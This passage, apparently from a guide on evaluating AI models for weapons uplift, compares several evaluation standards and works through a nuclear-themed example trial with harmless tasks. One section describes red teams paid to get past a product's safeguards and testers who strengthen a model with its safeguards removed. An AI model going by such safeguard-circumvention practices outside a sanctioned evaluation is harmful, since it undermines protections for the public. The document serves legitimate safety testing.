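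*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft of voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, gives the most detailed advice on describing the actor. It recommends a "threat profile" that sets out the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks where the model is relevant, and the harm itself. Its sample actors include a lone person with little expertise, a scientist with a PhD, and an organised group with some money. The detailed appendices cover only chemical weapons, biological weapons and hacking, so anyone testing for nuclear capability has to adapt them.

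Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, does cover nuclear weapons. He points out that making one involves many separate stages, from mining to manufacture, but he sorts a model's possible contributions by the kind of help:

- planning a production process
- troubleshooting
- writing code for simulations
- designing parts
- sending parts to a manufacturer

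A tester could draw up a grid with the production stages as rows and Stewart's kinds of help as columns. Each trial would cover one or two cells, and the grid would show how many remained untested. Untested cells matter because finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others, as one researcher told Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 2026). Stewart's judgements about what models could do in early 2024 are out of date, but the grid would still work.

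Stewart also lists screening questions. Two are about whether the model can produce relevant output and whether that output is new or only repackages what is online. The others are about whether blocking the output would be reasonable, legally necessary and practical. Testers should answer the two questions about the model first, so that the difficulty of blocking an output doesn't affect their judgement of how dangerous it is.

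The claim should also specify how practised the users are. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom complained that people often confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but a release decision usually depends on how well users would perform after that practice. Training participants to use the model before the trial would narrow the gap.

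### Fixing the decision rule

A decision rule commits the developer in advance to an action for each possible result, including an unclear one. Without a rule, a developer that wants to release the model can find a reason to discount a high score.

The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues makes such discounting easier to spot. They ask developers to report which scores would show that a dangerous ability was present or absent, whether they chose those scores before the test, and what result would have disproved their conclusion. They also ask how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. If the developer had only an afternoon, the results probably had little influence on the decision to release.

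The guides differ on which kind of error to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for any new claim that AI caused an effect, ten times stricter than the usual threshold, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to minimise false negatives and err on the side of caution when results conflict.

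The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different claims. Researchers who claim that a model gives uplift should meet the strict standard, while a developer that claims it gives none should show that its confidence interval excludes a material gain. When the results meet neither standard, the developer can use the trial guidelines' graded labels, which run from "suggestive" to "very strong", and decide beforehand what it will do if the evidence is only suggestive.

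### Testing the model and the product separately

The developer should measure the model's ability on a version without safeguards, since refusals can hide what it can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends improving performance by adjusting prompts, adding software tools and training the model further. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for that when interpreting the result.

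McCaslin and colleagues want the report to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques. Including failed attempts would also help readers see whether performance was still improving when the testers stopped.

The deployed product needs a separate test, in which a red team tries to reach a defined goal despite the safeguards. The institute recommends choosing people with no stake in the model's success, rewarding them for getting past the safeguards, and waiving any terms of service that forbid the attempt. A red team usually has less time than a real attacker, so the developer can compensate by giving it an easier task or more information.

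If the version without safeguards gives no material uplift, the product is unlikely to give any, provided both had the same tools. A chatbot that can search the web may be more useful than the model alone. If the version without safeguards does give material uplift, the release decision depends on how well the safeguards work and whether the developer can keep the model's parameters from being stolen.

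Either version of the model can change during a test. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse more requests while his team was designing a study, though its name stayed the same. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model, filters and tools throughout the trial. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to do the same.

### Strengthening expert questioning

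Free conversation is still a good way to begin, because it can reveal dangers that nobody listed. The testers can then turn each suspected danger into questions for a structured test, which should compare the model's answers with answers from other sources.

Suppose some mechanics want to know whether a new repair chatbot is better than last year's. They write thirty questions in advance. Owners with no training rephrase half of them, so that the mechanics' vocabulary doesn't improve every answer. Staff ask each chatbot every question three times, always in a fresh conversation. Someone with only a search engine also writes one answer to each question. The mechanics then grade all 210 answers in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. At five minutes per answer, grading takes each mechanic 17.5 hours.

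If the new chatbot averages 7.1 out of 10, the old one 6.9 and the search engine 6.8, the new chatbot's advice is good but adds little. A mechanic who saw only its answers might have assumed that such good advice wasn't available elsewhere. If the search engine's answers average 4 instead, the chatbot probably adds something to what is public, which is the second of the five claims. The test still doesn't measure uplift, because nobody has tried to use the answers.

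The comparison depends heavily on who uses the search engine. A librarian with two hours per question and an unmotivated student with ten minutes could lead to opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI tests need more rigour and transparency. The report should at least state the searcher's training, time and pay.

Staff can disguise a chatbot's style by giving all the answers the same layout, but rewriting the text may remove mistakes that the graders should see. A better precaution is to ask the graders to guess the source of each answer. A grader who always guessed the new chatbot would be right 43% of the time, because it wrote three of every seven answers. If the graders do much better than that, the blinding has failed and the evaluators should report this.

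Several experts should grade every answer, and each should finish grading before discussing the answers with the others. McCaslin and colleagues ask for reports to include the level of agreement between graders and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests structured techniques such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their estimates. The report should include the estimates from before and after the revision, because experts may move toward agreement out of politeness as well as because they were persuaded.

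The developer should keep every answer, along with the prompt, settings and scores. Under the STREAM standard, a developer may leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms receipt in the report. The developer should still include a sample question in the public report, with the dangerous parts removed, and state whether it is typical of the test.

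### Running the trial

The controlled trial should test the dangers that the experts found most plausible. Paskov and colleagues discussed studies with a median of 110 participants, including some in other fields such as medicine and software. A trial of that size, split into two groups of 55, can detect a gain of about half a standard deviation, but it is far too small to detect a doubling of a rare outcome.

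Participants differ in how well they use AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing their skills on the first day, because people judge their own ability poorly. It also recommends giving them time to practise with the model. One researcher in the RAND interviews thought someone who had never used a chatbot might show little uplift, yet succeed after six months of practice.

People in the control group may use AI secretly. Organisers can lend them laptops that block AI sites, schedule the groups at different times, or offer an amnesty at the end to anyone who admits using a model. Bonuses for success make participants behave more like determined attackers, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

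Even when graders are blinded, participants know who has the model, and some may work harder because they expect it to help. This is realistic if the aim is to predict what attackers would do, since they would know too, but it could favor the better-known model in a comparison of two.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests recording speed, confidence and motivation in addition to the main outcome. It also recommends looking closely at the best performers, because a few exceptional successes may matter more than the average.

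### Independent review

Reviewers should approve the plan before the trial and inspect the records afterwards. Good reporting can't replace this review. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer could fully meet their reporting standard with a badly flawed test, as long as it described the flaws clearly enough for readers to find them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes four levels of openness: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, having an outsider verify them, and repeating the work. For weapons tests, verification is the most useful level that evaluators can usually achieve. A reviewer can check that the plan was written before the data were collected and that the code produces the published numbers, while the plan, data and code stay private.

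Two analysts should work separately when the result is close to the threshold. The trial guidelines cite research on published social science studies, in which 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original broad conclusion but only 34% came close to the original numbers.

The guides are useful at different points in the process:

| Guide | Most useful for | What it asks for or offers | Main limitation |
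|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart | Dividing up the claim | The kind of help, and whether it is new | No trials, scores or thresholds |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Planning the whole process | Threat profiles, cheap tests first, strong elicitation, tests with and without safeguards | No detailed advice on nuclear weapons |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Reporting the results of question sets | 28 items, including thresholds, active safeguards and disagreement | Not sufficient for expert conversations or trials |
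| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Designing and judging trials | 33 guidelines, including fixed model versions and p below 0.005 | Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies |
| Paskov and colleagues | Anticipating practical problems | Solutions suggested by people who have run trials | Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company |

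Their advice on shortcuts also differs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute would let a developer start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results were worrying or unclear. The trial guidelines caution against partial adoption, because strength in one part of a study can't make up for a gap in another. The institute's approach seems better for deciding whether to run a trial, and the guidelines' stricter approach for judging a completed one.

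### A nuclear example

Suppose a developer wants to test whether trained non-specialists with the AI model are more likely to complete a harmless engineering project in eight weeks than similar people without it. The participants have general engineering training but no nuclear experience. The project combines two of the stand-in tasks suggested earlier, machining a metal part and running a model chemical plant, and instruments measure whether each result meets the specification.

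The machining task fits Stewart's category of troubleshooting well, since his example is a user asking about flaws in a machined part's finish. Both groups get the same workshop, manuals and internet access, with AI features blocked. One group also gets a frozen version of the model without safeguards.

The number of participants depends on the main outcome. If it is a quality score, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, each group needs about

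2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

people, or 64 after a small correction. If the outcome is completion, and they want to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196

people, or 199 by a slightly more exact formula. Completion takes three times as many people here, partly because a yes-or-no outcome treats a near miss and an immediate failure alike. With the threshold of 0.005, the groups would need about 110 and 340 people.

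The developer chooses completion, because the claim is about completion, and counts anyone who leaves as not having completed the project. It defines a material gain as at least 10 percentage points. With 199 people in each group, the rule could then work like this:

| Completed without the model | Completed with it | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 (−5.9 to 5.9) | No material uplift |
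| 20 | 30 | 5.0 (−1.5 to 11.5) | Unresolved |
| 20 | 40 | 10.1 (3.1 to 17.0) | Uplift, possibly material |
| 20 | 55 | 17.6 (10.1 to 25.1) | Material uplift |

If 30 people complete the project with the model, the difference isn't statistically significant, and a careless evaluator would report this as "no uplift". If 40 do, the trial has detected a gain of the size it was designed for, but hasn't shown that the gain is material. A developer that wants a firm answer either way needs a larger trial. Without one, its decision rule should treat both middle rows as reasons to keep the safeguards.

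The organisers can't tell how closely these tasks resemble weapons work, because some of the relevant information is secret, so reviewers with security clearances have to judge. They should judge the tasks as a set, since outsiders could learn from separate ratings which skills matter most. For the same reason, the organisers should choose the tasks from public sources without the reviewers' advice. Letting the reviewers reject the whole set before the trial could save a lot of money, though outsiders would learn a little from a rejection.

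The reviewers then publish an unclassified verdict in wording that they agreed with classification officials before the trial, so that their choice of words can't hint at anything else. It might read:

- **Relevance of the tasks to the claim about weapons:** limited
- **Confidence:** moderate
- **Reviewers who disagreed:** one of five
- **Applies to:** this model version, these tasks, and people with this training
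- **Does not cover:** acquiring nuclear material

The verdict gives no reasons, so readers still have to trust the reviewers. But it is more informative than a statement that government experts tested the model, because readers learn how far the trial's result applies. The developer would need a separate test, perhaps a trial of written plans, of whether the model helps with acquiring material.

### When the model changes

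Nobody can rerun a large trial for every new model. One researcher in the RAND interviews said a trial is not "a static benchmark that you can just rerun", because each repeat needs new participants.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests comparing the new model with one whose effect on people is already known. If a trial found that model A gives material uplift, and model B does much worse than A on cheaper tests of the same skills, B probably gives less uplift than A, though it could still give some. If the trial instead found that A gives no material uplift, but B does much better than A on the cheaper tests, the trial offers little reassurance about B and the developer needs to run another.

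Each new model should always be compared with a model that has been through a trial, not with the most recent release. Otherwise, small gains could add up unnoticed, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. The cheaper tests also need to measure something that affected people's success in the trial. If most participants failed because they chose the wrong method, a test of how well the model chooses methods is a better guide than a test of its general knowledge.

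A developer has reason to repeat an evaluation even when the model has not changed, because new tools, weaker safeguards or more skilful users can make the same model more dangerous. The developer could let each verdict expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

### Cost, delay, hazardous records and secrecy

Large trials are expensive, and a single developer has little reason to pay for one whose only effect may be to restrict its product. Paskov and colleagues suggest that governments and charities could fund studies of several models. If four developers each ran the trial in the nuclear example, they would need 1,592 people in total, or 995 if they shared one control group. The developers would have to agree on the tasks and the baseline, which would also make their results easier to compare.

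A trial may also finish after the model is out of date. The developer can partly address the delay by releasing the model with strong safeguards and relaxing them if the results support that. An old result is also still useful as a baseline for later models. The developer of an open-weight model can't adjust its safeguards after release, so the trial, or a close comparison with a tested model, has to happen before release.

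The records of expert questioning are themselves hazardous, because an attacker who stole a file of the model's most dangerous correct answers wouldn't need to question the model. The developer should keep few copies, store them off ordinary company systems, and let reviewers read them on site. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents. Reviewers could then confirm years later that nobody had since removed embarrassing answers. Trials with harmless tasks carry much less of this risk, so their organisers could publish most of the data.

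The need for secrecy often doesn't justify leaving details out of a report. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Publishing these details would not help an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests publishing how the developer chose its experts, what kinds of actor it considered and how it estimated risk. It would restrict details such as full scenarios, newly discovered pathways and information about specific pathogens.

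If officials won't let the cleared reviewers publish a verdict on a test of a model's nuclear capability, the developer should say that it has no public evidence about that capability.

### What a developer can do in two weeks

Two weeks is too short for a useful uplift trial. With ten people in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was about 1.3 standard deviations. Watching a few people use the model could still reveal problems that experts miss, but the developer shouldn't report the result as a measurement of uplift. It can do a smaller set of things well:

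1. **Day 1:** Write down the claim, the actor, the baseline and the decision rule, and send a dated copy to an outside reviewer.
2. **Days 2 to 4:** Run automated tests on the version without safeguards, and on an older model that has been through a trial, if there is one. Record how much effort went into elicitation.
3. **Days 3 to 9:** Have at least three experts explore the model for half a day and then grade the 210 unlabelled answers, with someone using a search engine as the baseline.
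4. **Days 8 to 11:** Have a red team test the product with its safeguards on.
5. **Days 12 to 14:** Let the outside reviewer check the records, apply the decision rule, and publish the results with any disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template that would cover the automated tests.

This schedule works only if the developer has already hired the experts, agreed on terms with the reviewer and set up secure storage. A nuclear evaluation also needs people with clearances and a government office willing to host them, and arranging this is likely to take more than two weeks.

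The results can justify stronger safeguards immediately. They can justify a reassuring conclusion only if the model does clearly worse than an older model that a trial has shown to give no material uplift on the same tasks. Otherwise, the developer should say that uplift is unresolved and give a date for the trial. If it releases the model before then, it should add safeguards or limit who has access.
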